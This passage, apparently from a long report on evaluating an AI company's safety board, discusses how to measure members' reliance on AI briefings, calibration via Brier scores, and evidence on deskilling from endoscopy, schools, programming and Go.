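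The choice of approach can change the verdict on the same people. Under the older approach, underreliance is a wrong final decision after right advice. The board made 10 such decisions in 110 cases, or 9%. The newer approach includes only the 40 cases in which the AI could have corrected a member, so the rate is 25%. An evaluator comparing a board with published results therefore has to check which cases each study counted.

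Twenty of the 22 studies recruited novices, mostly lay people or online workers, and about half set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. These studies provide little evidence about how experienced leaders respond to advice in their own field.

Asking people how much they trust the AI would be quicker, but Raees and Papangelis warn that high trust may only mean that the system tends to agree with the person. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's stated reliance on an AI and how often they followed it, so stated reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. How often people follow an AI also doesn't show whether they follow it at the right times.

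### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

After seeing the advice, the board's members were right in 108 of the 140 cases, and the AI was right in 110. They would have done slightly better by copying it, so they seem to have relied on it too little. But they also seem to have relied on it too much, because they gave in to wrong advice 12 times and rejected right advice only 10 times.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out this contradiction in published research and trace it to a definition that mixes two failings. A person may follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, or follow it at a sensible rate but in the wrong cases.

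To separate them, Guo and colleagues first define a person's reliance level as how often they choose the AI's answer when it differs from their own. The board chose the AI's answer in 42 of 60 disagreements, or 70%. Someone who could always tell whether the board or the AI was right would have chosen it in 40, or 67%, so the board's reliance level was almost perfect.

The next step is to compare the board with an imagined person who also switches 42 times but picks the best cases for it. That person would accept all 40 useful corrections and make two mistakes, getting 58 of the 60 cases right. The board got 38 right. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most that good judgement could add to the better of two simple policies, always following the AI or never following it. Here, always following it is better and gives 40 right answers, so good judgement could add 20.

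$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{60 - 58}{20} = 0.1 \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{58 - 38}{20} = 1.0$$

Nearly all of the board's loss comes from failing to tell good advice from bad. A lecture on the dangers of trusting AI would help little, because the members might switch less often but would reject good advice along with the bad.

This calculation assumes that the file always contains enough to show who is right. If members couldn't tell, their best policy would be to follow the AI in all 60 disagreements, and 70% reliance would be too low. An evaluator needs to know how much a careful reader could have worked out from the file before calling a level of reliance too high or too low.

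Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT) with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that people did follow it somewhat too often, but this hurt their performance only slightly. They lost much more by accepting its answers on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that they would have done better by always following it than they did with any kind of assistance. A set of vignettes on which the AI is that much better can't show whether people judge its advice well, because good judgement could improve almost nothing over always following it.

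### What explanations do to reliance

If people mainly struggle to tell good advice from bad, an AI that shows more of its reasoning should help. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, with 240 people who judged whether used cars' asking prices were reasonable. GPT-5.1 gave them advice that was right in 75% of cases. Some participants saw only its overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the technical details. Half of each group also received written explanations.

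Participants who saw only the overall verdict followed right advice 67.8% of the time and wrong advice 56.2% of the time. With separate verdicts and explanations, they followed right advice 77.4% of the time and wrong advice 64.6% of the time. The gap between the two rates grew only from 11.6 to 12.8 points. Accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, but mostly because people followed the AI more often and it was usually right. They still did worse than the AI alone.

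The separate verdicts persuaded participants only when the verdicts agreed with each other. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the overall advice was right equally often whether the two verdicts agreed or not, but participants couldn't know that, and agreement between two sources is usually evidence that they are right. Agreement is weaker evidence when both verdicts come from the same AI. If one model writes the technical, legal and commercial sections of a board's briefing, and all three favour release, members may feel that three advisers have confirmed the decision.

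(The study used a one-step design, without a first judgement, so its rates include people who would have given the AI's answer anyway. They are not directly comparable with Schemmer's ratios.)

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), an earlier study that did use the ratios, found a similar trade-off. Explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance.

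*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results for LSAT questions. The AI was right on six questions out of ten. When participants saw only its answers, they agreed with 62.5% of the right ones and corrected 27.5% of the wrong ones. When they also saw explanations written by ChatGPT-5, they agreed with 89.2% and corrected 47.5%. Greater willingness to follow the AI can't explain both improvements, because it would have led participants to correct fewer wrong answers.

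In the same researchers' studies of visual puzzles, explanations gave no such benefit. In one of them, 27 people recorded an answer, revised it after seeing the AI's answer, and could revise it again after an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed after the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation, even though accuracy had not improved.

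The results may differ because a reader can check a logical argument line by line against the question, while a verbal account of a visual pattern or a car's value is harder to verify. This is a guess, since each LSAT group had only 20 people. If it is right, a briefing should tell members where in the file to check each premise. A longer argument for the recommendation might only make them more confident.

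### When people rely on the AI too little

Most of the experiments so far are about people who follow bad advice. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) produced the opposite problem. They asked 46 people to diagnose colds, influenza or dengue fever from lists of symptoms. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer. The researchers had trained one version of the AI on equal numbers of cases of each disease and another on data with far too many dengue cases. This class imbalance made the second version suggest dengue too often.

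Participants saw 30 right and 30 wrong suggestions from each version, so both were equally accurate in the test. But average relative AI reliance fell from 0.55 with the balanced version to 0.12 with the unbalanced one, while relative self-reliance rose from 0.58 to 0.75. Participants had apparently noticed that something was wrong with the unbalanced AI and stopped listening to it, even when it was right. The two ratios added up to 1.13 with the balanced version and 0.87 with the unbalanced one, so participants were also worse at telling the unbalanced AI's right suggestions from its wrong ones. A board whose AI always leans towards release might likewise ignore it when release is the right choice.

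People can also give too little weight to good advice that has no visible bias. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky showed 1,501 Americans statements drawn from Wikipedia, each with an AI's estimate of the chance that it was true. The estimates were calibrated, meaning about 80% of the statements given an 80% chance were true. The researchers told participants this, let them search the web and paid them more for accurate answers.

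Overall, participants classified 73.5% of the statements correctly, almost exactly what they would have achieved by always following the AI. But they did better than the AI when it was unsure, getting 62% right when its estimate was 50%, and worse when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%.

They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was completely unsure. So they let the AI save them work and then failed to give its answer enough weight. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to people's overconfidence in what they had found out for themselves, and hardly at all to distrust of the AI. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. (The separation of overconfidence from distrust depends on a statistical model that the researchers had not registered in advance.)

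In a second experiment, leaving the confident cases to the AI and the rest to people raised accuracy from 72.3% to 74.9%. The AI was GPT-4o, which is now old. The researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, the best division of labour would barely improve on leaving every statement to the AI.

Shaw and Nave's participants, by contrast, followed wrong advice about four times out of five. The two sets of results are hard to reconcile if people simply trust AI too much or too little. They fit together better if people are poor at judging when to trust it, because the same person can then trust it too much in some cases and too little in others. The form of the advice may also matter. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave a rationale for its answer, while Agarwal and colleagues' participants saw only a number.

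A test of board members' reliance on an AI should count both the mistakes they accept and the correct advice they reject. If it counted only accepted mistakes, a member who always ignored the AI would get a perfect score. Agarwal and colleagues could call their participants' caution excessive because they could check the AI on tens of thousands of statements. An AI that advises on a few releases has no such record, so a board member's caution may be justified.

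### A security task with human and AI advisers

An earlier experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested reliance in a security setting and, unlike most of this research, included human advisers. The participants were 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They had a few seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Most then received a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

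People changed their answer in 23% of cases. The human analyst changed more minds than the AI when the advisers were described as well tested, but the AI changed more when they were described as still in training. In the researchers' statistical model, the chance of switching after AI advice was about 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most.

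Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak at moderate knowledge to automation bias among people who know just enough to be overconfident. Their main outcome can't establish this, because it counts every change of answer alike, whether the person accepted a correction or gave in to a mistake. People with moderate knowledge may have relied on the AI too much, or the others may have relied on it too little. The researchers also acknowledge that the task resembles the work of junior military personnel more than that of the leaders who act on their reports. The design is still worth borrowing. An evaluator who tests the same advice under a staff label and an AI label, and records a first judgement before showing the advice, can calculate both of Schemmer's ratios for each label.

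### Calibration without an answer key

All the ratios so far require a known right answer, and there isn't one for whether the company should release its model. Two partial substitutes for these ratios don't require a right answer.

The first is to break off pieces of the decision that time will settle. Ruth can forecast several events related to the release, see the AI's forecasts and then revise her own. These events will all resolve whichever way the board votes:

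| Event | Ruth's first forecast | AI's forecast | Ruth's final forecast | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers get past the filters within 90 days | 30% | 70% | 60% | Yes |
| An independent retest puts the model above the cyberattack limit | 50% | 20% | 30% | No |
| A practice withdrawal takes more than two hours | 20% | 60% | 50% | No |
| A rival releases a model as capable within six months | 60% | 90% | 80% | Yes |

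The Brier score is the average squared distance between the forecasts and what happened. With $p_i$ for each forecast and $o_i$ for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not,

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Ruth's first forecasts score 0.235, the AI's 0.125 and her final ones 0.135, so the advice helped her.

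The Brier score also rewards people for reporting what they believe. If Ruth believes that an event has a 60% chance, she can expect a score of 0.24 if she reports 60% and 0.40 if she reports 100%, and lower scores are better. Scoring rules with this property are called proper, and Agarwal and colleagues used one to pay their participants.

An evaluator can go further and ask how much weight Ruth should have given the AI. If $f_i$ is her first forecast and $a_i$ the AI's, the single weight that would have given her the best Brier score is

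$$w^* = \frac{\sum (a_i - f_i)(o_i - f_i)}{\sum (a_i - f_i)^2} = \frac{0.47}{0.50} = 0.94$$

Her actual weights average about 0.71, so by this measure she relied on the AI slightly too little. But four forecasts are not enough to judge her. If the outside testers had failed to get past the filters, the best weight would have been 0.14, and she would have relied on the AI far too much.

Forecasts also cover only the factual premises. No future event will settle how much risk the company is entitled to impose on strangers, and a member could forecast all four events well without knowing which of them should change the vote.

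The other substitute is to compare reliance with the strength of the evidence. An evaluator writes two versions of a briefing with the same recommendation and length. One reports that three outside teams each tested the model for a month, and the other that a single team tested it for an afternoon. Members record how strongly they favour release, from 0 to 100, before and after reading a randomly chosen version. If the strong version moves them by 30 points on average and the weak one by 28, they are responding to the recommendation and hardly at all to the evidence. Specialists only need to agree that the first version describes better evidence, even if they disagree about whether to release the model.

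The evaluator can also vary something that should not affect reliance, such as whether the AI states its conclusion once or repeats it in three sections. If members' reliance is calibrated, it should change with the extra testing but not with the repetition.

A scale can also show how the AI influences members who already agree with it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of advice on personal and moral questions, cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. Schemmer's ratios exclude cases of agreement. If a member favours release at 60 and moves to 90 after reading a bad argument for it, the scale records the change even though the member's vote stays the same.

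### How the first judgement changes the second

Members normally learn about a case from the briefing, but the two-step protocol has them read the file, or a neutral summary of it, and form a first judgement beforehand. This may change how they treat the advice. Asking for a first judgement is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people work harder before they can accept an AI's answer, and Raees and Papangelis list it among the measures that have improved reliance. The protocol may therefore make a board look better calibrated than it is in ordinary meetings.

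The direct evidence on whether it helps people to judge a case before seeing the AI's recommendation is mixed. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's recommendation together with the case, while others made their own prediction before seeing it. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiment and found that the best results participants could have achieved differed between the two groups, and they suggest revisiting the original conclusion. An evaluator can test the effect of a first judgement on a board's own vignettes by asking for one on a random half of them and comparing the final decisions between the two halves.

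A recorded judgement may also be harder to give up. In Cohen and colleagues' staged puzzles, each extra point of confidence in the first answer lowered the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. Sticking with a confident answer is reasonable if confident people are usually right, but Agarwal and colleagues' participants were often confident and wrong. As with the unaided interview, members should keep their first judgements private.

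Agarwal and colleagues raise a different concern, that people may report their first views strategically if they know a system will combine them with the AI's. In a test, a member who wants to seem independent could similarly guess what the AI will recommend and record that as a first judgement to avoid having to switch later.

With repeated use, even an honest first judgement may stop being independent of the AI. As von Felten and colleagues' participants worked through 60 cases with the version that suggested dengue too often, they chose dengue increasingly often even before seeing its advice. If a board's first judgements drift towards its AI's in the same way, the board and the AI will disagree less, and members will seem to need the AI less when they have in fact picked up its biases.

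## Does their understanding grow or fade over repeated use?

When board members' first judgements become more like their AI's, the members may be learning from it or losing the habit of thinking without it. A single test can't distinguish between the two, so an evaluator has to test the same people without the AI at intervals over months of use and see whether their scores rise or fall.

The work that members produce with the AI cannot replace these tests. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of asking an AI, then alone again. The researchers' predictions of final scores from the middle phase were systematically too high for people who had used the AI. Members' own impressions are also a poor guide. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), 27% of participants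 reported getting better at spotting false claims over repeated conversations with an AI, while their measured performance fell.

### Three reasons for a low score

Suppose Paul scores badly on an unaided test after a year of AI briefings. He may once have known how a slow withdrawal changes the case for release but forgotten it through lack of practice. He may never have learned it, because an AI had done this part of the work since his first meeting. Or he may still know it but make little effort because he is used to getting help.

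The remedy depends on the cause. Practice might restore a lost skill, but someone who never had the skill needs teaching, and someone who isn't making an effort may only need to know that a colleague will ask them questions.

One person can face several of these risks. Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that an expert in one field may still be a learner in another. A lawyer on the safety board could lose some of her skill at reading contracts and never acquire any at reading cyberattack tests. Over the years, failure to acquire skills may be the larger danger, because members retire and their successors may never have worked without AI.

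### Comparing the changes in two groups

An evaluator needs to test people without the AI before they start using it, to distinguish skills they lost from skills they never had. A comparison group that works from staff briefings over the same period shows how scores would have changed without the AI. Ideally, the evaluator randomly assigns people to AI or staff briefings.

Suppose 40 members of several companies' safety boards take part for a year, half with AI briefings and half with staff briefings. The tests at the start and end of the year cover familiar topics, such as legal liability, and a new one that the briefings introduce during the year, such as a new method of testing models. The average scores out of 100 might be:

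| Group and topic | Start of year | End of year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI briefings, familiar topics | 80 | 74 | −6 |
| Staff briefings, familiar topics | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| AI briefings, new topic | 20 | 36 | +16 |
| Staff briefings, new topic | 20 | 56 | +36 |

The estimated effect of the AI briefings is the difference between the two groups' changes, which statisticians call a difference in differences:

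$$\text{familiar topics: } -6 - 0 = -6 \qquad \text{new topic: } 16 - 36 = -20$$

On familiar topics, the AI group's score fell 6 points. On the new topic its score rose, but by 20 points less than the staff group's. An evaluator who averaged the scores for the two kinds of topic and had no comparison group would have seen the AI group's score rise from 50 to 55, and might have told the boards that AI briefings improve understanding.

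The 6-point drop could still come from low effort. To check, the evaluator can give both groups another test and offer a reward for each good answer, announcing it only as the test begins so that people can't study for it. If the AI group catches up on the familiar topics, its members still had the skill and weren't using it. If the gap remains, a real loss of skill becomes more likely.

The test questions should use new cases, because a member may remember how the AI corrected one claim but still be unable to judge the next. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) argues that immediate correction, transfer to new claims and change over time each need a separate comparison.

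Small effects are hard to detect this way, because the result combines four averages, each with its own error. If each average has a standard error of 3 points and the errors are independent, the result has a standard error of $\sqrt{4 \times 3^2} = 6$ points. The 20-point shortfall would be clear with that much error, but the 6-point loss would not. Testing the same people twice usually helps, because each person's general ability largely cancels out.

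Tests with planted errors have the same difficulty. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) calculates that a test with 100 errors and 100 sound cases measures the square of $d'$ only to within about 0.8. In the paper's illustration of fading skill, the loss is 0.37 per period. To detect a loss that small, an evaluator would need more cases, repeated tests or results from several teams.

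The same paper proposes that organisations intending to give AI to every team introduce it to one group of teams after another, in random order, so that the teams still waiting serve as a comparison for those that already have it.

### Did endoscopists lose their skill?

The best-known field evidence of a lost skill comes from endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland in the three months before and the three months after AI detection came into routine use, counting only examinations done without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the change and 22.4% of 648 after it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

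No comparison group of doctors kept working without AI, so a change in season or in the mix of patients might explain the fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published criticism. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection rates, and two other measures, adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly. The critics find this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. That seems a little too strong, since a measure that is noisy or counts rare events can miss a real decline.

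Another criticism is that Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Those times would have helped to distinguish lost skill from low effort, because doctors who have begun to hurry can miss the same growths as doctors who have become less skilled.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

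| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group did significantly better or worse than at the start. The inexperienced group's apparent gain, from 31.9% to 36.3%, almost disappeared in a statistical model that allowed for differences between doctors. Several doctors with low detection rates had done few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average.

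Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline in Poland may have been temporary, which would reconcile it with their own results. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when they worked without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. If the decline was temporary, a change in effort or in the habit of looking would explain it better than a lost skill.

Chance could also explain the difference. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio comparing the last phase with the first runs from 0.76 to 1.12. An odds ratio of 0.76 would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the one in Poland. The Norwegian trial also lacked a comparison group, and its inexperienced doctors had well over a year to improve, which could have hidden a loss.

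### Skills that people never acquire

The evidence on learning is stronger because several experiments assigned AI at random. Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran one with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes four 90-minute mathematics sessions across about fifty classes in autumn 2023. Some pupils practised with only their textbooks and notes; some had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT; and others had GPT Tutor, which included advice from teachers. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails, generative AI can harm education* explains that GPT Tutor gave pupils hints instead of answers.

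Fan reports that GPT Base raised scores on practice problems by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%, compared with pupils who had no AI. All pupils then took an exam without AI. The GPT Base group scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had AI, while the GPT Tutor group did not score detectably lower.

These pupils were practising material from that term's lessons, so their lower exam scores mainly reflect material they had not learned. Lower effort may also have contributed, since other researchers have found that people give up on problems sooner after an AI assistant is taken away. For a board, the comparison between the two chatbots may matter more than the 17% figure, because it suggests that how an AI helps people can determine whether they learn.

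The experiment on programmers that Oertel and colleagues describe is a clearer case of people not acquiring a skill, because none of the participants had used the programming library before. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with the library. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the marks (the paper gives 17%), and had not completed the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill people need most when they check an AI's work.

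Participants knew the quiz was coming, according to Anthropic, the AI company that published an account of the research, so low effort on it is an unlikely explanation. The difference seems to have arisen during the tasks, when programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors and had to fix them, while those with AI ran into a median of one.

Scores also varied with what people asked the AI. The four who had it write all the code averaged 39%, and the seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. The two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so better programmers may have asked better questions. The comparison group had web searches and written instructions but no human helper.

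In their first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after explicit warnings. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports on a mathematics learning platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared. According to Fan's summary, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve, and their scores rose when nobody supervised them but fell on supervised tests of what they remembered. Board members' scores may rise in the same misleading way if they take "unaided" tests at home.

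Consultants are closer to the people who advise boards. *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports a trial at Boston Consulting Group in spring 2024 in which consultants did data science tasks outside their normal work. One group had GPT-4 and training in using it, while the other had training in using websites such as Stack Overflow. Among the 487 who completed their tasks, those with GPT-4 scored 49 percentage points higher in coding, 20 in statistics and 18 in prediction. The two groups did equally well on five technical questions they answered afterwards without AI.

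The consultants with AI produced much better work than the others and knew no less at the end, so this was not a loss of skill. But their success with AI did not measure what they had learned, and it left them with a worse sense of the AI's limits. On the four problems in the final survey that GPT-4 could not solve, they rated its chance of success 5 to 10 points higher than the other group did. A board in their position would keep whatever understanding it had but become less able to judge when to rely on the AI. The trial lasted hours, though, and people who work with AI for a year may learn more about both the subject and the tool.

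### When people learn from AI

Some trials have found gains. Fan describes one by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people, some of whom had used an AI assistant, took supervised tests without AI. Those who had had access to the assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of that gain remained a week later. It came mainly from people who had asked for explanations. Those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In another trial, with 968 participants, people practised responding to others with empathy. They did the work themselves while an AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations.

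Some gains and losses appear only after a delay. Fan also cites an experiment in which people who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than others on a surprise test 45 days later. An evaluator should therefore include at least one test some weeks after the last briefing.

The longest record of people learning from AI comes from the board game Go. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and superhuman programs later became available to everyone. Shin and colleagues (2023) used such a program to rate more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. The moves improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before, and these new moves became better.

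Professionals play their matches without AI, so this is evidence of better unaided decisions. However, there was no comparison group, and other changes in how players train may have helped. Players may also have memorised the openings the programs play most often. An AI graded the moves, so players would score higher just by imitating AI. This is less of a problem in Go because the programs reliably beat the best humans, so a move they rate highly is usually good. An AI that advises a board's members has no such record, so if their judgements came to resemble the AI's, that would not by itself show that they had improved.

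Schut and colleagues (2025) tried to teach four leading grandmasters chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself the game. They searched its internal activity for concepts that were useful in play but rare in human games. The grandmasters solved positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in them and then solved a second set of the same kind. All four did better on the second set. Practice or easier positions might account for some of the improvement, since the study had only four players and no comparison group, but the players could not have succeeded by repeating answers because the positions were new.

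Go and chess players study with AI between games and then play alone, and they can check thousands of positions against a reliable guide. Members of a safety board could similarly argue through past cases with an AI between meetings and then decide a new case without it, but they have no comparable guide to check their judgements against.

### Drawing what members think causes what

A member's test score may stay level while their picture of the situation changes completely. Researchers can track such changes with causal maps, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to their effects. Political scientists were already drawing them from policymakers' documents in the 1970s. An evaluator can also ask members which factors affect which others while they don't have access to the AI or its text.

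Suppose Omar goes through six possible links in January and again in December, and specialists have agreed on which ones exist:

| Possible causal link | Specialists | Omar, January | Omar, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater ability at cyberattacks leads to more harm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More filter failures lead to more harm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More customers with access lead to more harm | Yes | No | Yes |
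| Slower withdrawal leads to more harm | Yes | Yes | No |
| More time per task leads to a higher score on the cyberattack test | Yes | No | Yes |
| Better filters make the model itself less capable | No | Yes | No |

Omar changed four of his six answers. Three changes were corrections and one was a new mistake, so he went from three errors to one. The evaluator couldn't detect this improvement from a count of changes alone, which is why they need the specialists' map as well as Omar's earlier one.

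Mapping the AI's briefings is also worthwhile. If none of them mentioned withdrawal all year, that may be why Omar dropped the link. When several members lose the same link at the same time, the briefings are a more likely cause than separate lapses of memory. As with test scores, a comparison group is needed to show how much the members' maps would have changed with staff briefings.

Using the same list of factors each time makes maps easy to compare, but the list also gives hints. A member who would never have thought of withdrawal may recognise its importance on seeing it there. The evaluator can therefore ask members to name the factors in their own words before showing them the list. A simple map also omits the size of each effect. A member who knows only that filter failures cause harm can't judge whether one more failure in a hundred should change the vote.

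Gary and Wood (2011) linked this kind of knowledge to performance. MBA students ran a company in a simulated market, and the researchers tested how well the students understood it. They asked whether a rise in one factor would raise or lower another, and what would happen in small scenarios. Students with more accurate knowledge used better decision rules and got better results. They did not need to understand the whole market if they understood its key principles.

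This supports scoring the links behind load-bearing premises separately from the rest, because a member may be able to decide well with an incomplete map if those links are right. It is weaker evidence that improving someone's map would improve their decisions, since stronger students may have been better at both. The simulation also gave Gary and Wood something a real board lacks, a set of known equations against which to mark every answer. (Whether simulated decisions can represent real ones is a separate question.)

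### Learning when results come late

People who make repeated decisions can learn the wrong causal links if the results come too late to show which choice mattered. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, tested this with a naval battle game. Each of the 26 players in the analysis commanded five aircraft in six games of up to seven minutes. Once a minute, one AI recommended how many aircraft should defend the player's carrier, and another recommended how many should attack the enemy's. The players made the final decision and saw their score at the end of the game.

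The timing of the defence affected the score most. Players tended to score higher when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, which was not what the defence AI recommended. After a bad result, however, many players kept the same defensive strategy and delayed their attack instead. After good results, they were more likely to leave the attack as it was.

Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong decisions. They infer this from what players changed, so other explanations are possible. For example, a player who delays an attack after a heavy loss may be keeping aircraft in reserve out of caution, without any theory of what went wrong. The experiment also had no group without AI advisers, so it doesn't show that the AI made this kind of learning harder.

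Still, if players can correct the wrong thing after seven minutes, a board could easily do so after seven months. Suppose customers misuse a released model and the board tightens the filters, when the real cause was a test that had underestimated the model's abilities. The members would feel they had learned from experience, but their causal maps would be worse than before. An evaluator can check for this by revealing a bad outcome in a vignette, asking each member which premise failed, and comparing the answers with the file.

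A theoretical model by Dirk Lindebaum and three colleagues in the *Academy of Management Review* predicts when managers will learn from working with AI and when their judgement will weaken. The model, described in the University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026), focuses on practical wisdom, which managers build through experience, reflection and dealing with other people. The researchers expect this wisdom to decline when managers under intense time pressure use AI as a shortcut, because they stop asking questions and looking for other views. They expect it to grow when managers know they will have to justify their decisions, because AI often explains its answers poorly and these managers have to fill the gaps themselves.

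The model is theoretical, but parts of it agree with experimental findings. Asking for explanations was associated with better learning among Shen and Tamkin's programmers, and people tend to think more carefully when they know in advance that they will have to justify a decision. The model's weakest step may be the assumption that gaps in an AI's explanations prompt reflection. Readers have to notice a gap before they can fill it, and a fluent explanation can hide one. In Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles, explanations made people more confident without making them more accurate.

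An evaluator could test the model by randomly varying how much time members have with an AI briefing and whether they expect to defend their decision. If the model is right, unaided scores should fall over the year among hurried members who expect no questions and rise among those who expect them.

### What else changes during a long study

A developer may replace the AI several times a year. If members' scores fall in the spring and recover in the autumn, the members may have adapted to the AI, or a new version may write clearer briefings. The evaluator should record which version wrote each briefing and, if the developer allows it, keep one version for the whole study. Keeping one version makes the results easier to interpret, but they will describe an AI that companies may no longer use.

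Members also leave. Suppose a board of seven has an average score of 60, and the two weakest members, who each scored 40, step down. The average of the other five is

$$\frac{7 \times 60 - 2 \times 40}{5} = 68$$

If a board's low scorers leave, its average score may rise by 8 points although nobody has learned anything. Comparing each remaining member's score with their own earlier score avoids this error, but it leaves out the members who resigned. If the members who think hardest resign because AI briefings make the job dull, their departure is an effect of the AI. The evaluator should therefore also report who left each group and how well they had been scoring.

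People also learn from taking repeated tests. In the logic puzzle experiment, people who never asked the AI for help improved substantially between the first unaided test and the last. Using different cases of equal difficulty each time keeps members from remembering the answers, and giving both groups the same tests makes the comparison fair. But each unaided test is still an hour of practice without AI. Four of these hours a year might be enough to prevent the decline the evaluator is looking for, and the study would then wrongly reassure boards that never test their members. To find out, the evaluator can leave a random part of each group untested until the end of the year and see whether the AI briefings did more harm among those members.

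## How much can a few real decisions show?

An evaluator who observes the safety board's real meetings for a year sees four decisions. That is too few to estimate almost any rate precisely, and the obvious ways of getting more data from them help less than they seem to.

### The arithmetic of four decisions

Suppose each of the year's four briefings contains one planted error, and Ruth finds three of them. Her observed detection rate is 75%. An exact 95% confidence interval shows which true rates are compatible with this result. At the lower end of the interval, she would find three or more errors only 2.5% of the time. At the upper end, she would find three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) gives both ends in terms of the beta distribution, a family of curves for proportions that most spreadsheets can calculate. For $x$ errors found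 out of $n$,

$$p_L = \text{Beta}^{-1}(0.025;\ x,\ n-x+1) \qquad p_U = \text{Beta}^{-1}(0.975;\ x+1,\ n-x)$$

For Ruth, the interval runs from about 19% to 99%, so she may miss four errors in five or hardly any. If she found 15 of 20 errors, the interval would narrow to about 51% to 91%, but at one error per decision, it would take five years to test her on 20.

The textbook formula for the standard error, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, is worse. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that it gives zero when every answer is right, as if four successes proved that Ruth never misses an error. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, because exact intervals tend to be wider than necessary. But the Wilson interval for three out of four still runs from about 30% to 95%, so a better formula doesn't solve the problem.

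A clean record is weak evidence too. Say Ruth meets the minimum standard in the unaided interview on all four decisions. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give an upper limit for the true failure rate when there have been no failures in $n$ cases. At 95% confidence, it is

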